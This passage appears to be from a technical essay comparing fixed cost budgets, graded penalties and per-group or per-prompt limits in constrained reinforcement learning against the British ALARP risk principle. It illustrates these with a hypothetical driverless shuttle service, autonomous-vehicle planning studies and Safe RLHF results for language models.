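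Some agents exceed the cost limit by too much to be described as using their budget. In Liu and colleagues' tests, TD3-Lag averaged a cost of 390 on a hopping robot, against a limit of 5. Other agents finish far below the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that SACLag, another algorithm with a multiplier, finished with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks but earned less reward than PPOLag on both. They described some policies on a harder task as "overly conservative" because they "underutilize the available safety budget". HSE would want to know whether the extra reward justified using more of the budget.

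Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps some pressure on cost by adding a second multiplier that does not fall when the policy returns within the limit. One version finished at a cost of 12.6 under a limit of 25, with a reward of 25.6, only slightly less than SAC-PID's reward at twice the cost. However, the method is meant to stop the swings, and it applies no extra pressure to actions it predicts to be within the limit. It does not test whether a further reduction in cost would justify the lost reward.

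### When a budget matches the ALARP decision

The best defence of a fixed budget is that ALARP also has a stopping point, at gross disproportion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, notes that a risk owner who reaches that point may choose to deploy the system. An operator that can find the point can write it down as a budget.

Let R(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn within a budget of d. The graph of R against d is the reward-cost frontier. The frontier is concave if each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Choosing between policies at random ensures this, because randomizing between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their rewards and costs. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same shape in practice. PPOLag lost much more reward when they lowered its limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they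 raised the limit to 35.

Suppose that the operator measures reward in pounds and must pay up to p for each expected death it prevents, where p is the disproportion factor times the value of preventing a fatality. The ALARP choice is then the policy that maximises J_r(π) − p × J_c(π). Let d\* be the expected deaths under that policy. On a concave frontier, a designer who sets the budget at d\* gets the same result as one who charges the price p. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this equivalence, provided that some policy keeps expected deaths strictly below the budget.

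For the hypothetical shuttle service, a disproportion factor of 3 and a value of £2 million per death prevented give a price of £6 million per death prevented. Measure A costs £1.25 million for each death it prevents, B costs £5 million and C costs £50 million. The operator must therefore adopt A and B but may refuse C, which leaves 0.5 expected deaths a year. A budget of 0.5 expected deaths a year, or 1 in 20 million per trip, therefore has the same requirements as the ALARP analysis.

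A budget is also easier to check than a penalty. Ray and colleagues pointed out that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. An inspector can compare a policy's measured cost with a budget of 0.5 without knowing how the operator trained it.

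However, the operator has to know the frontier before it can find d\*. The proof covers all possible policies, but an operator sees only those that its own algorithm finds. In Liu and colleagues' results, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 reduced TD3-Lag's reward by 0.04 points for each unit of cost removed, and SAC-PID's by 0.63 points, more than 15 times as much. An operator that tried only SAC-PID could wrongly conclude that the reduction was not reasonably practicable.

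### How the budget goes out of date

The budget d\* depends on what the measures cost, how well they work and what price the law puts on a death. The hypothetical shuttle service would need a different budget if any of these changed:

| Change | Measures the operator must adopt | Matching budget, in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.5 |
| A new technique cuts the cost of C from £1 million to £0.1 million | A, B and C | 0.48 |
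| New data show that B prevents 0.02 deaths a year, not 0.1 | A | 0.6 |
| A new legal definition sets the factor at 2 | A | 0.6 |

If C becomes cheap, the old budget of 0.5 will be too loose, and training will not reveal this because the policy still meets it. If B turns out to be less effective, the old budget will be too strict, because even all three measures together would leave 0.56 expected deaths. The operator would then have to slow the fleet down, whether or not the delay was out of proportion to the gain in safety.

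Growth can also make a budget out of date. If the hypothetical shuttle service doubled its trips, a budget of 1 in 20 million per trip would allow one death a year instead of 0.5. A control room with a fixed running cost would then prevent twice as many deaths for the same money. The control room might become reasonably practicable even though neither the technology nor the risk per trip had changed.

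### Tightening the budget on a schedule

A designer could try to build the duty into the budget by lowering d at regular intervals. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service starts with a budget of 1.0 expected deaths a year and cuts it by 10% every year. Suppose also that it applies each safety measure to the whole fleet or not at all, and adopts one only when it would otherwise exceed the budget.

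The first cut, to 0.9, forces the operator to adopt measure A, which brings expected deaths down to 0.6. Measure B becomes necessary only in the fifth year, when the budget falls to 0.59, although under a factor of 3 the operator should have adopted it at the start. In the seventh year the budget falls to 0.478, which the operator cannot meet because all three measures together still leave 0.48. The schedule is therefore too slow at first and impossible to meet later, because the 10% annual cut is set without regard to what the measures cost.

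A very large multiplier λ during training can be a warning that the budget is close to impossible to meet. In *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), the optimal multiplier is at most 1/φ if some policy can beat the limit by a margin φ and rewards are scaled between 0 and 1. This bound goes to infinity as φ shrinks to zero. If no policy can meet the budget, the update rule keeps raising λ for as long as training lasts. The weight on cost then exceeds anything that gross disproportion could justify, and large multipliers can also make training unstable.

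It is better to tighten a cost budget in response to evidence than on a fixed schedule. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a threshold that tightens when a measured ratio rises above 1. The system then replaces any action that breaks the tighter threshold with one that has a lower predicted cost, or with a cautious fallback. However, the threshold returns to its original level when the ratio falls again. It responds to a warning sign in operation, whereas an ALARP review must also respond to developments that make further risk reduction more practicable, such as a cheaper sensor.

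For the hypothetical shuttle service, a review could start whenever near-miss data changed the risk estimate, a supplier offered a new device, or the official value of preventing a fatality rose. The operator could also test the frontier by retraining the policy with a slightly lower budget. If the lost reward was worth less than p for each expected death prevented, the operator would adopt the lower budget and test again.

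Such tests are noisy. Tomilin and colleagues found that, across their tasks, the 95% confidence interval on an agent's final score from five training runs extended about 22% either side of the average, so a 3% loss of reward would be hard to detect. Under *Edwards*, the operator has to show gross disproportion, so inconclusive tests alone would not justify keeping the higher budget. The operator would need more runs or a stronger argument.

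A review can also find measures that training cannot, such as a second sensor or a safer crossing. Training searches only among the policies available to a given vehicle on given roads, and no policy can add either one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws a similar contrast. A company can meet a simple threshold with any safety measures that bring the risk below it, whereas ALARP may ensure that efforts to reduce risk continue. A fixed budget can therefore express a ceiling, or record what an operator decided on a particular date, but it cannot express the duty to reconsider that decision.

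## How can a hard ceiling be combined with a graded penalty below it?

A designer can keep the cost budget as a ceiling and add a separate penalty for all the risk below it. Training then favors safer policies even among those that already meet the ceiling. British rules on dangerous chemicals had the same structure, and engineers in Munich have simulated a driverless car with a cap on risk and a graded penalty below the cap.

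### The exposure-limit precedent

In 2001, British regulators set two kinds of limit on substances that workers might inhale. One, the "occupational exposure standard", applied where a substance seemed harmless below some threshold. Regulators set it at a concentration they judged to carry minimal risk, provided that ordinary good practice could achieve it. HSE considered a workplace that met the standard to be in or near the broadly acceptable region.

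A "maximum exposure limit" normally applied where the health effects were serious and nobody could identify a safe threshold. Regulators set it at the level that was reasonably practicable in the activity where exposure was hardest to control. Most employers could therefore keep exposure below the limit, and they had to do so where reasonably practicable. HSE placed this limit at the boundary between the tolerable and unacceptable regions.

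The difference between the two limits helps show when a fixed budget is enough. Ray and colleagues defended stopping at the budget because they thought safety requirements had a saturation point, and an exposure standard rests on a similar assumption. Expected deaths have no harmless threshold, so a budget for them also needs a duty to reduce them further once the budget is met, as the maximum exposure limit had. The exposure limits are a precedent only for this structure, since HSE pointed out that they did not correspond to its numerical boundaries for risk of death.

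Radiological protection adds an intermediate figure, the "dose constraint". The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, sets a dose limit for members of the public of 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources together. Each source, such as a power station, also has a lower dose constraint, which in Britain is 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new source. The operator uses the constraint to rule out designs that would take up too much of the limit, then "optimises" protection by reducing doses as far below the constraint as is reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors.

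The town in the hypothetical shuttle example could set a similar intermediate figure, because its residents also face risks from cars and lorries. It might require new shuttle designs to stay below two expected deaths a year, although HSE's ceiling corresponds to ten. The operator would still have to reduce the risk further below two where practicable.

### Building the hybrid

Let D(π) be the expected deaths a year under policy π, and R(π) the yearly reward in pounds. For the hypothetical shuttle service, the combined problem is:

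maximise R(π) − G(D(π)) over all policies π, subject to D(π) ≤ 10

The inequality is a cost budget set at HSE's ceiling. G is a penalty in pounds that increases by more with each additional expected death.

The ceiling has to be a separate constraint because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), a study of training systems that must meet several requirements, gives the same reason for separating requirements from objectives. If a designer combines everything into one weighted score, good results on one measure can offset a violation on another.

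To define G, the designer has to choose how the disproportion factor k changes with individual risk r. The curve used here is the author's own illustration, and HSE has adopted no such formula:

- k(r) = √(r ÷ 0.000001) for risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year
- k(r) = 1 for risks below 1 in a million a year

The factor is 1 at the broadly acceptable boundary and 10 at the ceiling, in line with the minimum figures in HSE's guidance for hazardous installations. It stays at 1 below the boundary, so a policy there still incurs a penalty of £2 million for each expected death. Without that penalty, training could raise the risk all the way to the boundary for a slightly faster service.

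If all 100,000 residents bear the same risk, then r = D ÷ 100,000 and the factor between the two boundaries is √(10D). The next expected death costs £2 million × √(10D), which is about £6.3 million at the present level of one death a year and £20 million at the ceiling. Adding up these prices from zero gives the total penalty:

- G(D) = £2 million × D, for D up to 0.1
- G(D) = £2 million × (⅔ × D × √(10D) + 1/30), for D between 0.1 and 10

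The 1/30 makes the two formulas agree at 0.1 deaths. Residents who bear more than the average risk would need their own calculation.

### Why measure B fails

The operator should adopt a measure if the penalty it saves exceeds its cost. For the three measures that the engineers proposed, the figures are:

| Measure | Expected deaths a year, before and after | Penalty saved | Cost a year | Average factor | Decision |
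|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 0.6 | £2.26 million | £0.5 million | 2.8 | Adopt |
| B | 0.6 to 0.5 | £0.47 million | £0.5 million | 2.3 | Refuse, narrowly |
| C | 0.5 to 0.48 | £0.09 million | £1 million | 2.2 | Refuse |

Under a flat factor of 3, the operator had to adopt B, because preventing 0.1 deaths was worth £0.6 million. Under the graded factor, the operator does not have to adopt B, because measure A comes first and lowers the factor. The factor is about 3.2 at the present risk, which would justify B, but only 2.4 after A has cut expected deaths to 0.6, and 2.2 after B has taken effect. B costs 2.5 times its unweighted benefit, slightly more than the average factor between those last two points.

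The order of the measures can therefore affect the result. If the operator could fit B alone to the present fleet, reducing expected deaths from 1.0 to 0.9, B would cut the penalty by £0.62 million and pass. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing complete packages. The yearly cost of the measures plus the remaining penalty is £4.28 million with no measures, £2.53 million with A, £2.56 million with A and B, and £3.47 million with all three. A alone has the lowest total, by about £31,000.

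### Training with the graded price

An algorithm cannot charge one fixed price for each unit of cost in this design, because the right price depends on the policy's total risk. It can instead estimate D for the current policy, reset the price p, improve the policy at that price, and repeat:

p ← £2 million × max(1, √(10D))

Unlike the multiplier in the budget method, which can fall to zero, this price stays at £2 million or more. The algorithm therefore keeps searching for ways to drive more safely that cost less than the penalty they avoid.

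In the earlier example of a faster and a slower policy, a budget of 1.0 selected the faster one. Under the graded penalty, the slower policy scores higher because its penalty is £2.26 million lower and its reward is only £0.1 million lower.

The operator could still toss a coin before each trip to choose between its present policy and one that causes 19 deaths a year, since the average would be exactly ten. But the penalty would rise by about £129 million a year, so the extra speed would have to be worth more than that.

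The operator also has to check separately, after training, that the model stays within the ceiling. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) examines methods that adjust multipliers during training. These methods approach the best achievable value of the objective but cannot guarantee that the trained model meets its constraints. In an experiment with fairness requirements, all but one of the constraints were violated in 30% to 45% of the training steps after accuracy had settled. Training can therefore look finished while the model still alternates between meeting and violating its constraints.

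### Algorithms that supply parts of the structure

**Resilient constrained learning** comes closest to the graded penalty. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, designed it for problems where nobody knows in advance how strict each requirement should be. The algorithm can relax a limit, but it pays for doing so. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the problem is:

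maximise J_r(π) − h(u), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d + u

Here u ≥ 0 is the amount of relaxation and h(u) is its cost. At the best solution, the reward gained from a little more relaxation equals the extra cost. An ALARP analysis is meant to find this balance, with the disproportion factor included in h.

A common choice is h(u) = βu²/2, where β is a positive constant that sets how fast the cost grows. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that the best relaxation is then u = λ/β, where λ is the multiplier. Substituting this into the ordinary update rule gives:

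λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d − λ/β))

The multiplier settles at a level proportional to the relaxation, so the price rises in a straight line with risk.

That line matches British law poorly. Suppose the designer sets d to zero, so that all risk counts as relaxation, and chooses β to give a price of £20 million per death at the ceiling. At 0.5 deaths a year the price is then £1 million, half the value of preventing a fatality, so the operator could refuse measures worth more than they cost. Setting d at the broadly acceptable boundary would also be wrong, because the price would be zero below it. The designer can reproduce the hybrid exactly by setting d to zero, replacing h with G and forbidding any relaxation above ten deaths a year.

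Hounie and colleagues tested their method on image classification and on training across separate devices, rather than on physical safety. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies, with an algorithm that searches for the policy and its limits together. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applied the idea to language models, with a separate constraint for each training example. With a quadratic penalty, its method relaxes the constraints that are hardest to enforce the most. A safety designer would need to prevent this at the ceiling, which must hold even when it is hard to enforce.

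**Log-barrier methods**, also called interior-point methods, supply a ceiling and a positive price throughout the range below it. For the hypothetical shuttle service, the objective would be:

maximise R(π) + μ log(10 − D(π))

The second term falls towards minus infinity as D approaches ten, so a policy that starts below the ceiling should stay there if the training steps are small and the estimate of D is accurate. The marginal penalty per death is μ ÷ (10 − D), where μ is a positive constant.

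This price rises mostly near the ceiling. If the designer chooses μ so that the price matches the hybrid's £6.3 million at one death a year, it is £5.7 million at 0.1 deaths and £57 million at nine. The price changes little over the range where measures A, B and C operate, so B would reduce the penalty by £0.60 million and pass, much as it would under a flat factor of 3. Algorithms also usually shrink μ during training to get closer to the solution of the original budget problem, which gradually removes the pressure to reduce risk. A designer who wanted to keep the price in place would have to hold μ fixed.

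**Thresholded lexicographic learning** ranks objectives in order of priority. With safety ranked above reward, the algorithm maximises:

min(−J_c(π), −d), and then J_r(π) among the policies that tie

All policies within the budget get the same safety score, −d, so reward decides between them. This reproduces the ceiling's absolute priority but applies no graded penalty below it. If every policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm chooses the one that exceeds it least, which is more useful than returning no answer.

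The result of such a scheme depends largely on where the threshold is set. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each of several driving rules its own risk measure and threshold. In its example, no path for the vehicle is best under every setting. The preferred path changes with the measure and threshold for collisions, and the choice between two other paths depends on how much departure from the lane is acceptable.

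**Budgeted Markov decision processes** let a designer train one policy that takes the budget as an input. The designer can see how the policy behaves with a budget of 1.0 expected deaths a year, then 0.9, without retraining it. The results give the reward-cost frontier, which the operator needs for Asquith's computation of risk against sacrifice. The method does not supply the graded price, so the operator has to find the point on the frontier where the reward given up per expected death avoided equals that price.

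The four approaches compare as follows:

| Method | Ceiling | Price that rises with risk | Price at very low risk | If no policy meets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient constrained learning | Only if the designer caps the relaxation | Yes | Zero inside the original limit | Relaxes the limit |
| Log barrier | Yes | Yes, mostly near the ceiling | Positive while μ is positive | Has no valid starting point |
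| Thresholded lexicographic learning | Yes | No | None | Chooses the lowest cost |
| Budgeted Markov decision process | Yes, at whatever budget the operator selects | No | None | Has no solution at that budget |

### A vehicle planner with a cap and a graded cost

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) combined a risk cap with a graded cost in software that plans a car's movements. The planner repeatedly generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner estimates the risk that each trajectory poses to each person. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by a harm score from 0 to 1, which depends on speed, mass, angle of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person.

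The planner sorts trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, expected to cause a collision, above the "maximum acceptable risk", and valid. It chooses only from the best level available. Among valid trajectories, it minimises a weighted sum of risk, delay and discomfort. If no trajectory is valid, it minimises risk alone.

The maximum acceptable risk is a ceiling, except in emergencies. The risk term penalises risk below the ceiling, but its weight does not rise with the level of risk and is not tied to the value of preventing a fatality. Geisslinger and colleagues left it to society to set the ceiling. Their ceiling applies to a single manoeuvre, whereas HSE's covers a year of exposure.

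*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) demonstrates a risk cap in a simulation of a car behind a slow scooter, with oncoming trucks. Without a cap, the planner overtook because the delay outweighed the added risk. With a cap of 1 in 10 million, the overtaking trajectories became invalid and the car stayed behind the scooter. The planner had no specific rule about overtaking.

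Geisslinger then tested different caps in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. The table gives the average risk over all planning steps, in units of 1 in 100,000, and the total harm score from the accidents that occurred:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk, no graded cost | Average risk, with graded cost | Total harm, with graded cost |
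|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

The graded penalty alone reduced average risk by 65%, the best cap alone by 34%, and the two together by 77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing risk in every decision, which a plain budget does not do. Adding a cap of 1 in 100,000 to the graded penalty still reduced total harm by a further 21%.

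*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) reported that lower thresholds can reduce risk. The table supports this only up to a point, because lowering the threshold to 1 in a million made the results slightly worse. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles, which follow fixed paths and cannot react, so slowing down or stopping can cause a collision that a human driver would have avoided. The simulations also produced few accidents, so the difference between harm scores of 12.00 and 12.73 may be noise.

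Total harm also doesn't show who suffers it. Geisslinger compared the graded cost with a "selfish" version that counted only the risk to the car itself. Total harm was almost the same, at 15.21 against 15.54, but the harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users was 1.50 with the graded cost and 3.41 with the selfish version.

### Where the hybrid can fail

The price curve is partly arbitrary. HSE's guidance suggests that the factor may need to be at least 2 near the broadly acceptable region. If the curve started at 2 and rose by a constant proportion to 10, measure B would save about £0.73 million in penalties and pass. B would also pass under the original curve if the value of preventing a fatality were £2.14 million instead of £2 million. Since *Edwards* requires the operator to show gross disproportion, refusing B because of such small differences would be hard to defend.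 A factor of 1 in the lowest region can also be challenged, because it gives no bias towards safety.

The choice of curve matters much less for the other two measures, because A passes even a break-even test and C fails unless the factor reaches 25. The operator could therefore test several plausible curves and ask a person to judge only the measures whose result changes between curves.

Errors in the cost signal are more serious because they change the penalty per death as well as the estimated number of deaths. If the operator's near-miss data led it to estimate half the true number of deaths, the calculated benefit of measure A would fall from £2.26 million to £0.80 million, a drop of 65%, compared with 50% under a flat factor. The same error could make a policy above the ceiling appear to comply.

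The Munich simulations show that risk estimates can be misleading. For three versions of the planner, Geisslinger found that the highest estimated risks were lower for the car than for other road users. When accidents happened, however, the car suffered the most harm, largely because it also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road. The estimates came from predictions about other road users and omitted these collisions, so a heavier penalty on estimated risk would not have corrected the problem.

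*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) combines a fixed penalty per unit of cost with a hard cap on cost, in a small simulated cleaning task whose reward deliberately differs from its true objective. A mathematical identity specific to the task turns the cap into a guarantee about the true objective. The hypothetical shuttle service has no such identity linking near misses to deaths, so it would have to check its cost signal against real accidents.

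A ceiling can also leave the algorithm with no acceptable policy. For a whole fleet, this normally means that no policy can both provide a service and meet the ceiling, because parked shuttles cause no deaths. The operator should then suspend the service unless it can make the vehicles or roads safer. HSE's framework also rules out activities that nobody can control adequately. HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises readily. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967.

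A single vehicle cannot always stop safely mid-trip. If a shuttle is sliding on ice, every available action may exceed its risk cap, but it still has to choose one. The Munich planner's rule of minimising only risk is suitable in that case. HSE allows comparable flexibility for emergency crews, who may briefly enter the unacceptable region to save lives. If an operator applied the same flexibility to the fleet's yearly total, it would no longer have a ceiling.

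Like a budget, even a correctly set penalty applies only to the options that the algorithm can choose. Outside training, the operator can use G to evaluate other measures, such as a second sensor, but only if someone has thought of them.

A price that rises with risk also falls once a measure reduces the risk. When measure A reduces expected deaths to 0.6, the price falls from £6.3 million to £4.9 million per death. A faster driving style worth £5.5 million for each death it causes would have failed before A but would now pass, so retraining could cancel part of A's benefit. The operator could prevent this by keeping the price at £6.3 million until its next review. At that price, measure B would be worth £0.63 million, and the operator would have to adopt it.

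## Whose risk should the budget limit?

The graded penalty was based on the assumption that all 100,000 residents of the hypothetical shuttle town bear the same risk. A cost budget limits only the total risk, however it is spread among residents. HSE's ceiling applies to each person separately, so low risk to everyone else in town does not justify exposing one resident to a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year.

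### The street beside the depot

Suppose that every hypothetical shuttle leaves and returns through one street, where 1,000 people live:

| Group | People | Yearly risk of death per person | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the depot | 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the town | 99,000 | About 5 in a million | 0.5 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |

The average is unchanged, and the total is still a tenth of a budget set at the ceiling. But the people beside the depot face five times the public limit. Nothing in training favors protecting them in particular, because a death there counts as much toward the budget as a death anywhere else.

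If the operator extended the service to a quiet suburb of 100,000 people, each with a risk of 1 in a million, the average risk would fall by almost half, but the depot residents would be no safer.

HSE acted against negligent landlords because of the same problem. The average risk from domestic gas, 1 in 1,510,000 a year, covered both people with well-kept boilers and tenants whose landlords had skipped the safety checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the population lived with unchecked appliances and suffered half the deaths. Their risk would be about 1 in 30,000 a year, 50 times the average.

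### The hypothetical person

An assessor can't use an individual limit without knowing whose risk to check. Assessing every real person would take too long because people differ in age, health and habits. Employers also have to control a hazard before anyone encounters it. HSE therefore uses a **hypothetical person**, an invented person with a fixed relation to the hazard. The hypothetical person may be the one most exposed to the hazard, or someone who lives at a certain place. For chemicals at work, it is often a healthy employee who works exactly 40 hours a week.

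Most hazards need several hypothetical people, usually one for each population at risk. For a nuclear site, HSE gave three examples:

- a child who is always in the nearest house
- someone who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the site's discharges
- someone who stays at the most dangerous spot throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather for it

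For the hypothetical shuttle service, the invented profiles might be a child who lives opposite the depot gate, a commuter who rides 500 times a year and a cyclist who shares the busiest road every day. The **most exposed group** is the real residents at highest risk, here the 1,000 people beside the depot. The assessor must also check that real people fit the invented profiles, because those who do not may need stricter protection.

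Fixing the exposure in advance prevents an evasion that HSE describes. Suppose a job at the depot carries a risk of 5 in 1,000 a year, five times the limit for workers. If the operator replaced the worker every month, each worker would face a risk of only about 4 in 10,000, although just as many people would die. The limit applies to a hypothetical worker who does the job all year, so the job would still exceed it.

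HSE is stricter about new housing than about existing homes. It advises against most new housing near a major chemical plant if a hypothetical resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the public ceiling. Refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making existing homes safer. The town could apply the same test to new flats beside the shuttle depot.

### Three ways to write the limit

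Let r_g(π) be the yearly risk to each member of group g under policy π, which is the group's expected deaths divided by its size. The designer can write **one constraint per group**:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to r_g(π) ≤ 1/10,000 for every group g

Each group then has its own multiplier, which rises while that group's risk is above the limit. Training would put an extra penalty on deaths beside the depot until the risk there had fallen by 80%. Groups can also have different limits, such as 1 in 1,000 for the operator's staff.

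A **limit on the worst-off group** requires the largest r_g(π) to be no more than 1/10,000, which is equivalent to giving every group that same limit. It becomes a different rule if the designer instead looks for the policy that minimises the highest risk. Training then keeps lowering that risk after every group has met the limit, even if total deaths rise.

A **constraint in each context** limits the expected cost of each kind of situation:

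E_π[c | x] ≤ d_x for every context x

Here x could be a junction, an hour of the day or a type of weather. The designer does not have to sort residents into groups, and the constraint can reveal a dangerous junction that each person uses only occasionally. However, it limits only the risk of each crossing, and a resident who crosses four times a day is exposed to that risk about 1,460 times a year.

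The graded penalty also changes when the designer applies it to each group separately. With the earlier curve, preventing one expected death is worth £20 million beside the depot, once the risk there is down to the ceiling, and about £4.5 million in the rest of the town. Suppose a £0.8 million barrier would then halve the depot residents' risk, preventing 0.05 deaths a year. The operator could refuse to build it under a penalty based on the town's average risk, which would value it at roughly £0.3 million, but would have to build it under the group penalty, which values it at £0.86 million.

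### The data each version needs

Group constraints require the operator to know who was involved in each near miss, how many people belong to each group and how often they encounter a shuttle. A driverless fleet does not collect all of this automatically, since camera footage does not show whether a pedestrian lives beside the depot. Constraints on contexts are easier to monitor, because the vehicles already record where and when each near miss happened and how often they passed without one.

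Deaths in a small group are too rare to show whether the group's risk is within the limit. On the street beside the depot, where the risk is five times the limit, there is still a 61% chance that nobody dies in a given year, compared with 90% if the risk were exactly at the limit. A year without a death is therefore weak evidence that the street is safe.

Near misses are more informative. If the operator records 1,000 near misses for every death, the depot street has about 500 a year, with a standard error of about 4%. Ten residents with the same individual risk would have only five a year, with a standard error of 45%. The ratio of near misses to deaths may also differ between groups, for instance because a collision is more likely to kill an elderly pedestrian.

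These wide estimates make it hard to identify the worst-off group. Suppose the town had 100 small groups, each with a true average of five near misses a year. The probability that at least one group would record 11 or more in a given year is about 75%. An algorithm that always protected the group with the highest count would often be responding to random variation.

Larger groups give steadier estimates, but their averages can hide a high risk to some members. If the operator grouped the residents of the depot street with 9,000 neighbours from the rest of the town, the average risk would be about 5.5 in 100,000, which is below the limit. The designer should therefore define groups by their exposure and fix them before looking at the results.

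### How exposure adds up

HSE's ceiling covers a year, but a shuttle's policy controls one trip at a time. When the risk per trip is tiny, a passenger's yearly risk is almost exactly that risk times the number of trips. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if each trip carries a risk of at most 2 in 10 million.

A fleet-wide budget is looser because it is based on the average resident. The hypothetical shuttle service makes 10 million trips a year for 100,000 residents, an average of 100 each if every trip carries one passenger. If all the risk fell on passengers, a budget at the ceiling would allow a risk of 1 in a million per trip. The average resident would then be at the yearly limit, and the commuter would be at five times that. The same shuttle carries both, so the per-trip limit should be based on the commuter's risk.

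The allowance shrinks further if residents also face risks from driverless taxis or delivery robots. Britain's dose constraint allows a new radiation source 30% of the public limit. The same share would leave the hypothetical shuttle service only 6 in 100 million per trip. Operators can't set their own shares fairly because they don't know how much risk the others impose, so a council or regulator would have to divide the allowance. The yearly limit must also cover every software version the operator uses that year, because an update doesn't reset residents' exposure.

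### From an average to every prompt

Researchers have tested constraints on individual contexts in language models, treating each user's prompt as the context. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of response people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF gives each response a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. A cost above zero means the response is unsafe, and training keeps the average cost at or below zero.

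Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identified a problem they call "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although its second answer is unsafe. Negative costs make this worse than the depot problem, because a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one, whereas no trip can cause fewer than zero deaths.

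Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, so the average violation is 2.5 and training penalises it. The penalty's weight rises to a maximum while any violations remain, and never falls. RePO trains safe responses only for helpfulness, so each prompt in effect has its own fixed budget, with no pressure to go below it.

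Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models against Safe RLHF and another method, SACPO, which also constrains the average. They measured safety with a cost model and, on a partly different set of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model and training method | Average cost | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
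| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's average cost well below zero, yet 23% of its responses were still unsafe. RePO produced fewer unsafe responses on both models without reducing their average helpfulness score. The GPT-4 figures are the more independent check, because RePO trained against the same cost model that supplied the other two columns. GPT-4 rated 28% to 31% of RePO's responses unsafe, so it did not meet a limit on every prompt.

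A stricter average limit may not fix the worst cases. *Every Sample Counts*, which gives each training example its own multiplier, tested this on a search-ranking task. Lowering the average limit left a long tail of large violations. With a separate constraint for each example, the average among the worst 5% of examples fell from 120 to 2.4. In a safety test, the model trained with separate constraints refused every harmful prompt and lost 5% of its score for ordinary helpfulness. Models trained with an average constraint or with earlier methods lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate.

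Most designers still limit the average because it is easier to enforce. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it is hard to make a neural network keep every possible response within the limit, as the strict version requires. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that enforcing a limit on every response leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their method penalises the model only if its average cost exceeds the limit, so the two answers with costs of −10 and 5 incur no penalty.

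Pandit and colleagues also give evidence that cost scores can be wrong. In one example, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a harmless answer about lock-picking in a novel at 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A constraint on average cost can still be met despite an occasional false alarm, but a constraint on each prompt would train the model away from that answer. However, Pandit and colleagues say that guarantees for individual cases are essential against prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and their own constraint does not provide such guarantees.

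*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate option, a training objective that averages over the worst fraction of possible responses to each prompt. Good typical responses to a prompt then can't mask its worst ones, and a single extreme response doesn't determine the result.

A limit on the risk from each prompt does not limit the risk to each person. Someone who sends thousands of prompts accumulates exposure, as a commuter does over many trips, and a harmful answer may hurt someone other than the user.

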